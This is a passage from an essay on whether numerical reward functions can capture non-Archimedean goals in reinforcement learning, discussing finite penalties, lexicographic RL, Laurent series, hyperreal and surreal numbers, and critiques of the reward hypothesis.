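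Real-valued rewards fail if the designer requires that each copy of x₁ be worth something but that no number of copies be worth as much as y. But the Archimedean property is enough to prove this. The proof needs only two theories and no infinite sequence, and it works even if y is only slightly stronger than x₁.

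## When a large finite reward can replace an infinite one

The simplest reply to Alexander is that a large enough finite number can replace an infinite reward. If one button gives an agent infinite pleasure and another gives 0.1 units, the agent would learn to prefer the first just as surely if it gave a million units. Engineers already make this substitution. Wirth and colleagues, whom Alexander quotes, point out that a program for choosing cancer treatments should avoid a patient's death no matter what, but that an infinite penalty breaks the usual algorithms, so designers have to pick an arbitrary finite one. As with infinite returns, a 1% risk of an infinite penalty would count the same as a 50% risk.

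Whether a finite number is good enough depends on how small the risks can get and how long the agent may have to wait.

### The red button and the blue button

In Alexander's counterexample, a red button always gives a reward of 1. A blue button gives an infinite reward on every press whose number is a power of 2 (the 1st, 2nd, 4th, 8th and so on) and nothing otherwise. The agent should keep pressing blue, because no number of red rewards adds up to one infinite reward.

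Now suppose each blue reward is 1,000,000. After press 2^19, the next blue reward is 524,288 presses away, and red would give only 524,288 in that time, so blue is still worth waiting for. After press 2^20, the next blue reward is 1,048,576 presses away, and red would give more than a million in that time, so the agent does better to switch to red and never go back.

A larger finite reward only postpones the switch. If blue gives a trillion, the agent switches after press 2^40. At one press per second, it reaches press 2^20 in 12 days and press 2^40 in about 35,000 years. If the agent will make at most N presses, any blue reward greater than N is enough, because it exceeds everything red could give. A finite reward fails only if there is no limit to how many presses the agent might make.

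Discounting makes the agent switch sooner. With γ = 0.99, a reward of a million that is 1,024 presses away is worth about 34 now, while red's payments over the same presses are worth almost 100. The agent therefore gives up on blue after press 1,024, or about 17 minutes. An infinite payment would still be infinite after discounting, since any positive fraction of it is infinite.

### Rewards that grow with the wait

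A critic could make the rewards grow, so that press 2^j gives a reward of 1,000,000 × 2^j. Each wait is twice as long as the one before, but the reward also doubles, so without discounting, blue is always more rewarding than red. Alexander answers that the critic is "hard-coding the correct actions into the reward function", which is possible only because we completely understand the two buttons. He thinks this kind of engineering would become intractable in the environments where an AGI would be useful.

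He is right that the critic has to know how long the waits are. Shakerinava and colleagues similarly acknowledge that a single number may be enough for a specific task when the environment is known and fixed. Their theory is about rewards that a designer can specify without knowing the environment.

The growing payments also have a problem that Alexander doesn't mention. The first five add up to 31 million and the first six to 63 million, so the agent would rather toss a coin for six payments or nothing, worth 31.5 million on average, than take five for certain. If the payments are all infinite and equal, five for certain is better, because the coin toss gives only three on average. The problem doesn't affect the choice between the two buttons, which involves no gambles, but it would matter if a designer used the same rewards elsewhere.

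The rewards also grow too slowly for an agent that discounts. With γ = 0.99, it stops choosing blue after press 2,048 instead of press 1,024.

### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose that ordinary rewards are between 0 and 1 per step and γ is 0.99. The ordinary total is then at most 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so an agent can never gain more than 100 by taking a risk. If a catastrophe costs M, and a risky option makes it more likely by p, the expected cost of the risk is p × M. The penalty outweighs any possible gain when

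p × M > 100, or p > 100/M.

With a penalty of M = 1,000,000, the agent refuses any risk above 1 in 10,000, whatever it stands to gain. It may accept smaller risks. For example, it will accept a 1 in 20,000 risk, with an expected penalty of 50, for a gain of 60. Someone who thought the catastrophe infinitely bad would refuse.

This assumes that the catastrophe happens immediately. If it happens 458 steps later, discounting shrinks the million to about 10,000, and the agent may accept risks of up to 1 in 100.

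Delay matters because a system can be doomed long before it fails, like a car that is too close to a wall to stop. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, study deterministic systems. They prove that if rewards are bounded and a doomed system always fails within some fixed time T, a finite penalty is enough to make the agent avoid failure whenever it can, while collecting as much ordinary reward as safety allows. Any larger penalty also works. But their formula for a sufficient penalty contains the factor 1/γ^T, which can be enormous for a short-sighted agent. For T = 458, the factor is about 100 when γ is 0.99 and nearly 10^21 when γ is 0.9.

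*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula for a finite penalty in tasks that involve chance and have no discounting. The penalty is the range of the ordinary rewards multiplied by D/C, where D is the longest time the task can be expected to take and C is the smallest difference in safety between two policies (rules for choosing actions). If the rewards range from −1 to 0, D is 100 and C is 0.01, the penalty is 10,000. As C approaches zero, the penalty grows without limit.

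In their simplest example, each step gives a reward of −1, and the agent can reach an unsafe exit in one step or its goal in two. If the penalty for the unsafe exit is 1, the agent takes that exit, but with any penalty above 2 it goes to the goal.

Choosing the largest penalty available can slow learning. When Nangue Tasse and colleagues trained an agent to cross a grid that contained lava, the agent took longer to learn with larger penalties. Rounding can also erase an ordinary reward when a computer adds it to a huge penalty. In the common 32-bit format for decimal numbers, 100,000,000 + 1 comes out as 100,000,000.

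### Why a finite problem always has a large enough penalty

Suppose a problem has finitely many states and actions. A policy is deterministic if it never chooses at random, and stationary if it always takes the same action in the same state. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 4^10 = 1,048,576 such policies. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that, with discounting, one of these policies is always the best lexicographic choice, even if the agent is allowed to choose at random. The same is true of ordinary real-valued rewards, so it is enough to compare these policies.

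Each policy has a probability of catastrophe (discounted like the penalty) and a total ordinary reward. Let δ be the smallest non-zero difference in this probability between any two policies, and G the largest difference in total ordinary reward.

1. There are finitely many policies, so δ is greater than zero and G is finite.
2. Choose M greater than G/δ.
3. If one policy is riskier than another, its extra penalty is at least M × δ. This is more than G, so no ordinary reward can make up for it.
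4. If two policies are equally risky, their penalties are equal and the ordinary total decides.

The policy with the highest score is therefore the lexicographic choice. In the table below, G is 70 and δ is 0.00001, so any M above 7 million works. When M is one million, which is too small, policy 4 scores highest, but when M is ten million, the highest score goes to policy 2, the better of the two safe policies.

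| Policy | Probability of catastrophe | Ordinary total | Score if M is 1 million | Score if M is 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 0 | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 90 | −910 | −9,910 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 | 80 | 70 | −20 |

The proof fails in open-ended settings because it assumes finitely many policies. The two buttons can be pressed any number of times, so the number of states is unlimited. Without discounting, G is infinite, because red can give any amount of reward during a long enough wait. Discounting makes G finite, but then there is no smallest δ, because the value of a blue reward approaches zero as the wait grows.

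Continuous choices can cause the same trouble. Suppose a driver can exceed the safe speed by any amount x, which brings a gain of x and a risk of x². A driver who puts safety strictly first chooses x = 0. A driver who multiplies the risk by a finite penalty M maximises x − Mx², which is highest at x = 1/(2M), so this driver takes some risk however large M is. If M is a million, though, the risk is only 1 in 4 trillion. If the risk were x instead of x², any M above 1 would keep the driver at the safe speed. Shakerinava and colleagues give the example of a path that cuts through an unsafe region to save distance. Whether a large finite penalty could prevent that shortcut depends on how quickly the risk falls as the shortcut gets smaller.

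Even in a finite problem, the penalty may incorrectly rank policies that choose actions at random. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that a single numerical reward can make any one deterministic, stationary policy the best, for example by giving a reward of 1 whenever the agent does what that policy would do. But the paper proves that, except in trivial cases, no such reward reproduces the lexicographic ranking of all policies.

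For example, an agent could toss a weighted coin at the start, then follow policy 3 with probability 1 in 1,000 and policy 2 otherwise. Its risk of catastrophe is one in a million, so it ranks below policy 1, which has no risk. But with M at ten million, it scores about 25, while policy 1 scores 20. A larger M would correct this case but would still fail if the chance of policy 3 were small enough.

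Skalse and Abate think the whole ranking matters because finding the best policy is often impossible in complex environments, such as robotics, so a learner must choose well between imperfect ones. A computer program has finite memory and can follow only finitely many policies, so some finite M would rank them all correctly. But the differences in risk may be so small that this M would be useless in practice.

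### A finite bonus for living forever

A bounded function can also rank an endless life above every finite one. Let T years of life be worth

1 − exp(−T/τ),

where τ is a fixed number of years, and let an endless life be worth 2. If τ is 100, a life of 100 years is worth 0.63 and one of 1,000 years is worth 0.99995. An endless life beats any finite one by more than 1, though nothing is worth more than 2.

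But this doesn't give endless life strict priority. A gamble with a chance p of living forever, and immediate death otherwise, is worth 2p. Someone with these values would give up a guaranteed 100 years for that gamble only if p were above about 32%, whereas someone who put endless life strictly first would accept any chance above zero. So although the function jumps between finite and endless lives, it satisfies the continuity axiom, which is about probabilities.

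A steady reward for each year of life, discounted over time, can produce the first part of the function but not the jump, since its total would approach 1 if life never ended. To produce the jump, a designer could drop the discounting and replace the infinite prize with a finite penalty for dying, crediting the agent with 2 at the start and deducting 1 + exp(−T/τ) if it died after T years.

### What the reward hypothesis requires

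Sutton's reward hypothesis is that all goals amount to maximising the expected sum of a numerical reward. If it is true, Alexander's worry is unnecessary. Bowling and colleagues point out that if one also accepts John McCarthy's description of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI.

They make the hypothesis precise by treating a goal as preferences among histories and gambles on them. A history is a finite record of what the agent observed and did, so an endless life isn't one of the outcomes. A reward captures the goal if it ranks policies in the same order as the preferences.

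The four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern (completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity) give each history a utility. The reward for a step can then be the change in utility that it brings. But that change may depend on everything that happened before, and the agent may not remember it all. The fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, removes this dependence. It requires that adding the same first step t to two futures multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a fixed factor γ(t), between 0 and 1. For example, if γ(t) is 0.9 and one future is better than another by 10, it is better by 9 when both begin with t. The utility of a history that begins with t and continues with h is then

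u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h),

where the reward r(t) depends only on the step itself.

The blue button's payments depend on how often the agent has pressed it, so they don't fit this equation unless the agent can see a count of its presses. Even with the count, infinite payments would violate continuity.

Continuity requires a break-even probability, and choosing a finite reward sets that probability. If red gives a reward of 1 and blue gives 1,000,000, the agent is indifferent between a certain red and a one-in-a-million chance of blue. Whether a finite reward is adequate therefore depends on whether the person whose goal it represents has a break-even probability. Suppose a hospital would accept up to a one-in-a-billion risk of killing a patient to spare that patient a week of pain. The penalty for death should then be exactly a billion times the penalty for the pain, and an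 infinite penalty would be wrong.

The proof for finite problems doesn't show that the hypothesis holds for someone with no break-even point. In that proof, the designer picks M after seeing how risky every policy is, but a reward that captured the goal itself would have to work for every gamble, including ones with much smaller risks.

### Criticism from 2024 to 2026

Later critics have mostly objected to axioms other than continuity. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) count the reward hypothesis as one of three assumptions that the field should re-examine. They ask researchers to remember what its axioms exclude, not to abandon the hypothesis. Completeness excludes the view that a walk on the beach and eating breakfast cannot be measured on the same scale, and independence excludes some kinds of risk aversion.

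Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, argue that living things violate both axioms. Their argument against completeness is that evolution produces organisms in different niches, such as grass and grasshoppers, which no single scale can rank. This is weak evidence about goals, because completeness is about one agent's preferences. A grasshopper may have complete preferences even if nobody can say whether it is better than grass.

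Their case against independence is stronger. They grant that an animal's various drives can often be combined into one number. But an animal that must gather food while keeping its risk of death to no more than, say, 1% has a different kind of goal. Suppose strategy X yields 10 units of food with a 2% risk, and strategy Y yields 4 units with no risk. The animal prefers Y, because X exceeds the limit. Now suppose that, whichever strategy it chooses, there is a 50% chance that it stays at home, with no food and no risk. X then yields 5 units on average with a 1% risk, while Y yields 2, so the animal switches its preference to X, which violates independence.

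A penalty can't reproduce such a budget reliably. In an example from Massiani and colleagues, the best policy within the permitted risk is to choose a dangerous but rewarding action 10% of the time. The agent always chooses this action if the penalty is below 10 and never does if it is above 10. At exactly 10, the agent is indifferent between all frequencies, so it may choose the action too often or not at all.

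An infinite penalty would do no better here than a large finite one, since the agent would never take the dangerous action either way. Lexicographic preferences violate only continuity, so Alexander's proposal to use richer numbers as rewards doesn't address objections to completeness or independence.

*A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) argues for eliminating the reward function, partly because maximising reward makes an agent's solutions hard to interpret. It also claims that no known way of breaking down value functions can solve a game as large as Zelda when rewards are rare, even with a perfect model of the game. This objection is about how agents compute, and changing a reward from a million to infinity would not resolve it.

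*The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) uses the distinction between an expression's form and its meaning, borrowed from linguistics and logic, to analyse how agents represent goals. This distinction is also useful for large penalties. In the table of four policies, a penalty of ten million and an infinite penalty are different expressions that lead to the same choice, but with the blue button they lead to different choices after enough presses.

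## How a finite system could represent non-Archimedean value

A finite system can rank one good strictly above another, so that no amount of the second makes up for having less of the first. Suppose an animal has one signal for safety and another for food, and neither can go above 255. It compares options by safety and considers food only when safety is equal. It would then choose an option with safety 200 and no food over one with safety 199 and food 255.

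A single signal could do the same job if outcomes are certain, because 256 × safety + food ranks all 65,536 combinations correctly. But like the single score for lives and money, it can misrank gambles. A 1% chance of raising safety from 0 to 1 adds only 2.56 to the signal on average, so an animal using this signal would choose a certain 255 units of food instead. An animal that averages each channel separately compares a safety of 0.01 with a safety of 0, and takes the gamble. Its value is non-Archimedean because it averages and compares the channels separately.

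Finite precision limits a system that compares options on safety first and uses food only to break ties. If the safety channel holds only whole numbers, a risk of 0.01 rounds to 0 and food decides the choice. Finer steps would register smaller risks, but some risks will always be too small to register. Saturation can also cause mistakes. If the first channel counts lives saved and stops at 255, saving 255 lives ties with saving 300, and the system picks whichever option comes with more food. A first channel that measures a probability avoids this problem, because a probability can't exceed 1.

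*Saturating utilities as a model*, a rough proposal on LessWrong, describes a way to squeeze several channels into one number when comparing possible futures. The score is

a₁ + k₁ × σ(a₂ + k₂ × σ(a₃ + …)),

where σ is an S-shaped function that levels off. If σ stays between 0 and 1 and k₁ is 1, everything after a₁ adds less than 1, so it can't overturn a difference of 1 or more in a₁. The proposal's author admits that it isn't clear how to deal with probabilities, and this score can misrank gambles too.

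### What a brain would need

Learning two channels is not much harder than learning one. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that dropping continuity from Bowling and colleagues' five axioms leaves much the same formula for value, except that rewards and values may be lists of numbers. Each channel could therefore carry one number from the list and learn from its own prediction error.

The brain would also have to keep the channels separate until it made a choice, and use the second only when the options tied on the first. A circuit could do this if a clear difference in the first signal blocked the second. Since neurons are noisy, the circuit would need some rule for how close two values must be to count as a tie. This is conjecture. The evidence for several dopamine channels doesn't show that any of them takes strict priority.

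### Laurent series

Alexander suggests two ways to change reinforcement learning. One is to draw rewards from a richer number system. The simplest he considers is the system of formal Laurent series, which are sums of powers of ε, a symbol that behaves like an infinitely small number. Positive powers of ε are infinitely small and negative powers are infinitely large. A series can include higher and higher powers without end, but it must have a lowest power.

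To compare two series, find the lowest power at which they differ. One of Alexander's examples is

- A = 5ε⁻¹ − 2 + 3ε + 4ε²
- B = 5ε⁻¹ − 2 + ε + 4ε² + 5ε⁶

A and B both begin with 5ε⁻¹ − 2, so their order depends on the next term. A has 3ε and B has only ε, so A is greater, despite B's extra 5ε⁶. Similarly, 999,999ε⁵ is less than 0.00001ε⁴.

These rewards can represent the earlier examples. The surgeon's blunders could get rewards of −1, −2, −3 and so on, and killing the patient could get −ε⁻¹. Each theory xᵢ could get a reward of i, and the stronger theory y could get ε⁻¹.

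But Alexander proves that Laurent series are still too limited for some orderings. Call y "an endless climb above" x if some endless sequence starts at x, rises significantly at every step, and stays significantly below y. The theory y is an endless climb above x₀. Now build a second tower of consistency axioms on top of y, put a theory above that tower, and carry on forever. This gives theories y₁, y₂, y₃, …, each an endless climb above the last. Finally, let z be a theory that proves all of these consistent together. No Laurent series can be z's score:

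1. Take positive series that share the same lowest power. If each is significantly greater than the one before, the number in front of that power rises by at least a fixed amount r each time, so it eventually exceeds any real number.
2. A series that is greater than all of them must therefore start at a lower power. So each endless climb lowers the starting power by at least 1.
3. The score of z has some fixed starting power, say −50. After enough climbs, the scores of the other theories start below −50 and exceed it, which contradicts the choice of z.

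(Negative scores don't help, because nothing can be an endless climb above another item and still have a negative score.)

The proof depends on the powers being whole numbers. With fractional powers, y₁, y₂, y₃, … could have rewards ε^(−1/2), ε^(−2/3), ε^(−3/4), …, which leaves ε⁻¹ for z. In general, if a real-valued score s preserves an order, the reward ε^(−s) makes every difference in that order infinitely large. Real-valued scores can preserve any complete, tie-free ranking of a countable set, so the small extension to real powers is enough for every such ranking of things an agent can type. Alexander's proof therefore doesn't show that anyone needs the much larger systems he turns to next.

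### Hyperreal numbers and the missing ultrafilter

Each hyperreal number comes from an endless sequence of real numbers. The sequence 5, 5, 5, … gives the ordinary number 5, while 1, 2, 3, … gives an infinite number called ω, and 1, 1/2, 1/3, … gives the infinitely small number 1/ω. Alexander and Pedersen (2024), in *Explicit Legg-Hutter intelligence calculations which suggest non-Archimedean intelligence*, explain comparing two hyperreals as an election in which each position votes for the sequence with the larger number there. For example, 2, 4, 6, … wins every vote against 1, 2, 3, …, so it gives the larger hyperreal.

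But 1, 0, 1, 0, … wins only the odd positions against 0, 1, 0, 1, …, and the even positions vote the other way. Someone has to rule which set of positions is a majority, and do the same for every other set, under these rules:

- Of any set and the set of all remaining positions, exactly one is a majority.
- Any set that contains a majority is a majority.
- The positions that two majorities have in common also form a majority.
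- No single position is a majority by itself.

A complete collection of rulings that obeys these rules is called a free ultrafilter. Logicians have used the axiom of choice to prove that free ultrafilters exist, but the axiom provides no way to construct one. They have also proved that nobody can exhibit one, so a programmer can't write a procedure that settles every election. Alexander concludes that this severely limits, and may rule out, the practical use of hyperreal rewards, although they might still be useful for proving general theorems about agents.

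Many comparisons don't depend on the ultrafilter. If one sequence is ahead from some position onwards, it wins under every set of rulings. In *Evaluating the Infinite*, the philosopher Toby Ord uses this to compare endless streams of value. For an agent that gets +1 at every step, the running totals are 1, 2, 3, …, so

1 + 1 + 1 + … = ω.

If an agent gets +1 at every step, its running totals are 1, 2, 3, … and the sum is ω. If it gets +2 at every step, the totals are 2, 4, 6, … and the sum is 2ω. If it gets +1 at every step but misses the first reward, the totals are 0, 1, 2, … and the sum is ω − 1. A one-in-a-thousand chance of ω is worth ω/1000. With plain ∞, all four values would be equal. Each reward is an ordinary finite number, and only the value of the whole stream is infinite.

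Some sums depend on the ultrafilter. The running totals of 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … are 1, −1, 2, −2, …, so the sum is (ω + 1)/2 if the odd positions are a majority and −ω/2 if the even ones are. Ord treats it as indeterminate whether such a sum is positive. Delay can also change a sum. Putting a single 0 in front of 1, 2, 3, … lowers the sum by ω, because the value at every step becomes 1 smaller.

Ord argues that his method removes a common reason for insisting on bounded utility, namely that infinite expected values cause trouble. But he acknowledges that any real chance of an infinitely valuable outcome still outweighs every finite good. The method also assigns values to wholes made of finite parts, so a designer can't use it to decide how large an infinite penalty a patient's death should carry.

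Hyperreal numbers can also represent priorities. If a takes strict priority over b, the pair (a, b) becomes the single number aω + b. *When no price is right* (2022) cites results by Joseph Halpern that numbers of this kind can represent every lexicographic preference, but that lexicographic systems of probabilities can't model every non-Archimedean preference.

### The Garden of Eden

Alexander and Pedersen describe an agent that must spend eternity in the Garden of Eden. If it never takes the forbidden action, its total reward is 1. If it ever does, the total drops to 0 permanently. On each turn, agent A has a 0.0001% chance of taking the forbidden action, and agent B has a 99.999% chance.

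After a million turns, A still has about a 37% chance of having obeyed every time. B's chance is one in 100,000 after a single turn and one in 10^50 after ten. But over infinitely many turns both chances fall to zero, so both agents have an expected total reward of 0, even though A behaves far better.

With hyperreal numbers, each agent's expected reward is the sequence of its chances of having obeyed after 1, 2, 3, … turns. Both rewards are infinitely small, but A's is larger because it is ahead at every position, so the comparison doesn't need an ultrafilter. It doesn't strictly need hyperreal numbers either, since one could prefer whichever agent is ahead at every time from some point on. Ord notes that this rule, the overtaking criterion, ranks streams exactly as his method does when the ultrafilter makes no difference.

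The example also differs from Alexander's earlier ones because the reward is always 0 or 1. The difficulty comes from averaging over an infinite future. Real numbers are still enough to identify the best policy, which never takes the forbidden action and has a value of 1. They are inadequate only for ranking two policies that are both certain to fail eventually.

Alexander and Pedersen use the example to question Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence. Legg and Hutter define an agent's intelligence as the sum of its expected rewards in all suitable computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones. The weights depend on the universal machine (roughly, the programming language) used to measure simplicity. Alexander and Pedersen choose this machine very carefully so that all environments except the Garden of Eden cancel out, and A and B both get an intelligence of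 exactly 0. They conjecture that more familiar machines produce similar paradoxes, but they haven't found an example.

### Surreal numbers

John Conway's surreal numbers include both the Laurent series and the hyperreals. They are built without an ultrafilter, in stages numbered by the ordinals, which continue past the finite numbers: 0, 1, 2, …, then ω, ω + 1 and so on.

A computer can work only with computable ordinals, those whose ordering a program can compute. No program can list codes for all of them without also listing some codes that don't represent an ordinal. Alexander infers that any AGI that runs on a computer can understand only some of these ordinals. If a task has rewards from a stage beyond the ordinals an AGI understands, he thinks the AGI can't understand the task either. He takes this as support for his earlier proposal to measure a machine's intelligence by the ordinals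 it understands.

But this undermines a premise of his main argument, that an AGI should have no trouble at least understanding and attempting non-Archimedean tasks. If every AGI that runs on a computer fails to understand some of these tasks, general intelligence can't require understanding all of them. A defender of real-valued rewards can then ask why an AGI must understand the particular tasks that real numbers can't measure.

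Alexander thinks Laurent series could be fairly practical for simple tasks. Surreal numbers seem to him the most promising route to AGI, but he hesitates to call them practical because all but the most trivial of them would require sophisticated machinery for symbolic logic.

### Comparisons without numbers

His other suggestion is preference-based reinforcement learning, in which a teacher tells the agent which of two actions, or sequences of actions, is better, instead of giving it a numerical reward. The teacher can rank y above every xᵢ without scoring any of them.

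This removes the numbers from the teacher's messages, but the agent still has to decide how to use those messages. If it fits a real-valued score to the comparisons, as is common, the original problem returns. The teacher can also make only finitely many comparisons, and some large but finite ratio will always fit them, as with the refusals of people who hold protected values. The agent therefore can't learn from comparisons alone that one good has strict priority, and must either assume it or receive it as a rule.

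### A learner with ranked rewards

Lexicographic reinforcement learning builds the rule into the learning algorithm. Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári published an early version in 1998. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues generalised it in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and proved that it can converge to the lexicographically best policy. The agent receives several ordinary rewards in order of priority. For each reward, it keeps a separate estimate, Qᵢ(s, a), of the discounted total that follows taking action a in state s.

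To choose an action, it first finds the highest estimate for the top reward and discards every action that falls short of it by more than a small tolerance τ. It then does the same among the remaining actions for the second reward, and so on, and picks at random from whatever is left. (It also occasionally tries a random action, so that it keeps learning.) Suppose it has these options:

| Action | Estimated safety | Estimated reward |
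|---|---|---|
| A | 0.990 | 1 |
| B | 0.982 | 2 |
| C | 0.974 | 3 |

With no tolerance, it chooses A. With τ = 0.01, it keeps A and B and chooses B for its reward. With τ = 0.02, it keeps all three and chooses C.

After each step, the agent moves its estimate for each reward towards

Rᵢ + γᵢ × max Qᵢ(s′, a′),

where Rᵢ is the reward it has just received and s′ is the new state. This is the standard rule of Q-learning, a common form of temporal-difference learning, with one change. The maximum covers only the actions that survived the higher priorities, so the agent doesn't count on future food that it could get only by being unsafe.

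The convergence proof requires bounded rewards, finitely many states and actions, and an agent that tries every action in every state infinitely often. So in theory, an agent can learn strict priorities from bounded signals. The proof also requires τ to be smaller than the smallest difference in value between actions (presumably the smallest non-zero difference, since the second reward matters only when actions tie on the first). Skalse and colleagues point out that a designer can't generally know this difference in advance.

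They tested several versions in three simulated environments, with safety first and performance second. The results were mixed.

- In a task where a cart balances a pole, all the lexicographic versions learned fairly safe behaviour. One based on Q-learning earned about as much reward as standard algorithms.
- On a grid with unsafe squares, where each move had a 10% chance of going in a random direction, that same version was the safest of all the agents but never earned any reward. Two other lexicographic versions were less safe and earned the most.
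- At a busy road junction, every algorithm crashed about as often as an agent that acted at random. The lexicographic agents still learned to reach their destination more often.

Skalse and colleagues describe the third result as a graceful failure, because the agents improved on the second goal when the first was too hard. A designer who really put safety first might prefer a car that stayed out of the junction.

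More recent work tries to avoid choosing a tolerance by hand. In *LPPG-RL*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier methods for continuous actions need thresholds matched to the scale of the rewards, which takes prior knowledge and repeated tuning. For each goal, their agent calculates which direction to adjust its policy in to improve that goal. It then rules out any direction that would make a higher-priority goal worse, and moves in the remaining direction closest to the one for the lowest-priority goal.

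For example, suppose the policy has two adjustable settings, safety improves in the direction (1, 0), and speed improves in the direction (−1, 1). Moving straight towards speed would reduce safety, so the agent removes the harmful part and moves in the direction (0, 1). A small step in this direction leaves safety unchanged. To keep the top goals improving, the agent often trains on only the first few goals, and sometimes on the first alone. In simulated two-dimensional navigation, Qiu and colleagues report better and more stable performance than two earlier methods. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which also projects directions this way, warns that its algorithm might be sensitive to noise in the estimated directions.

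Some rewards are called lexicographic but aren't. *EvoIdeator* (2026) trains a language model to produce scientific ideas, and scores each idea on five primary criteria and four secondary ones. If an idea meets at least four primary criteria, its reward is the number of primary criteria it meets. Otherwise, its reward is the number of all criteria it meets. As the formula is written, an idea that meets all nine criteria earns 5, while one that meets only three primary criteria and all four secondary ones earns 7. Giving five points for each primary criterion and one for each secondary one would rank every idea correctly, though it could still misrank gambles between ideas.

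### When the top tier decides everything

The main difficulty for any strict ordering is that real options are hardly ever exactly equal in the top tier. Suppose two actions are equally safe, but noise leads the agent to estimate their safety at 0.9901 and 0.9899. A strictly lexicographic agent will choose the first even if the second earns a hundred times as much reward, so its choice depends on noise rather than reward. Something like this may explain why the agent on the grid earned nothing, if staying away from the unsafe squares always looked slightly safer than heading for the goal.

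Commenters raised this objection to *Torture and dust specks and joy oh my*, a LessWrong essay that represents utility as a list ordered by severity. In its example, a world with one person tortured and 100 people with a dust speck in their eye has utility (−1, −100). A world with no torture and 3^^^3 dust specks, a number far too large to write out, is better, with utility (0, −3^^^3). One commenter replied that someone who cared infinitely more about avoiding a car crash than about arriving would never drive. An apparent tie in the top tier would only be a reason for more research, as with immortality and the green socks. Others concluded that the top tier might as well be the whole utility function.

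The essay's answer uses the example of choosing between granola and cereal. The destruction of the universe matters far more than breakfast, and one of the two foods might make it very slightly more likely. But nobody could detect the difference, and the time spent looking for it would be better spent on decisions that measurably affect the universe's survival. So people can choose breakfast by taste, and in general they can settle each choice at the highest level of value that it detectably affects.

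A critic pointed out that the granola company's owner might also have interests in oil, so buying granola might contribute to climate change. The critic argued that anyone who took the ordering seriously should list all such arguments and follow whichever side had even a slight advantage. The author agreed that someone who already knows of such a connection should act on it, but thought that many choices give no reason to expect a difference either way.

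This answer works for a person who has no estimate at all, but less well for a program that assigns a number to every option, because two calculated numbers will rarely be identical. The program would still need a tolerance threshold below which it treats differences as ties.

Another commenter suggested that small probabilities might be infinitely small. An infinitely small chance of an infinite loss can have a finite value, so it could be traded against ordinary goods. But the risk of a car crash is an ordinary real number that insurers can estimate.

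It is also unclear where one tier ends and the next begins. A critic imagined a list that runs from 50 years of torture through a broken arm and a papercut to a dust speck, with tiny steps between neighbours. If torture and specks are incomparable, some item must be infinitely worse than the next. The author replied that people differ in how much they can bear, so even a milder torture has some chance of doing the worst kind of damage. That smooths out the boundary, but it also makes the top tier affect more comparisons. A dust speck has some chance of making a driver crash, so it too would carry some expected top-tier harm.

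### What a tolerance gives up

Skalse and colleagues' tolerance τ lets lower tiers matter, and planners use similar devices. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) describes a planner that keeps every action whose top-priority cost is within a small slack ε of the best, then compares those actions on the next cost. But small concessions add up, and Skalse and colleagues prove that the agent may lose up to τ/(1 − γ) in top reward over the long run. With τ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, that is 1, so if the top reward is a probability of staying safe, the guarantee allows the agent to lose all of it. To guarantee a loss of at most 0.01, the designer would have to set τ to 0.0001, which noise in the estimates might easily exceed.

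A tolerance can also make choices inconsistent. In the table of three actions, with τ = 0.01, an agent that can choose only between B and C picks C, because their safety is within τ and C has more reward. If A is also available, the agent picks B, because C is too far below A, the safest option. Adding A reverses the agent's choice between B and C, even though it doesn't choose A. When it compares two actions at a time, it prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C, which violates transitivity.

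The threshold also treats similar risks very differently. With τ = 0.01, an agent will accept a 0.9% loss of safety for a slightly better reward, if the improvement exceeds the tolerance on that reward, but it will not accept a 1.1% loss for any reward. An agent with a large finite penalty requires a reward in proportion to the risk. The agent with a tolerance is therefore stricter about risks just above the threshold, and can be much more careless about risks just below it.

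## Mathematicians, infinite quantities and finite rewards

Mathematicians have worked with non-Archimedean quantities for well over a century. In set theory, one set is significantly smaller than another if you can match each of its members with a different member of the other set, but every such matching leaves out some of the other set's members. The set of whole numbers is significantly smaller than the set of all its subsets, which is significantly smaller than the set of all *its* subsets, and so on. Combining all of these sets produces a set larger than any of them. Alexander gives this as an example of a non-Archimedean structure, and set theorists measure the sizes of these sets with Georg Cantor's cardinal numbers.

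This suggests an objection to his argument about AGI:

1. Mathematicians reason successfully about infinite and non-Archimedean quantities.
2. Their reward signals are finite.
3. They gained this ability by learning from those signals.
4. Therefore finite rewards are enough to produce the ability, and an AGI doesn't need richer ones.

Premise 1 is hard to deny. Premise 2 is too weak, because finite signals need not amount to a single real number. Even two capped signals can give non-Archimedean value if one has strict priority over the other. To count against Alexander, premise 2 must be strengthened to the claim that a mathematician's rewards fit on one real-number scale. That claim is plausible, since no experiment has found strict priorities among the brain's reward signals, but nobody has proved it. Most of the dispute is about premise 3.

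A commenter raised a closely related objection with Alexander in a Hacker News discussion titled *Three Mathematicians We Lost in 2020* (_pius, 2021). Alexander had recommended the surreal numbers of John Conway, one of the three, for AGI research. The commenter asked why Alexander's argument didn't also prove that human general intelligence is impossible. People can learn about surreal numbers without neurons that fire at surreal rates, and the commenter expected an AGI to do the same by loading the numbers into its software rather than its hardware.

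The commenter also thought Alexander was asking too much of an AGI, and gave the example of the sentence "This statement is not true if written by xamuel", which uses Alexander's username. Alexander can't consistently assert it, but that isn't evidence that he lacks general intelligence. He replied that he had never required an AGI to do every task perfectly. He was arguing that a traditional agent can't even comprehend an environment with non-Archimedean rewards, whereas a genuine AGI could. He didn't respond to the suggestion about software, which is harder to answer because it describes a way to comprehend such an environment without changing the rewards.

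### How a finite proof covers infinitely many cases

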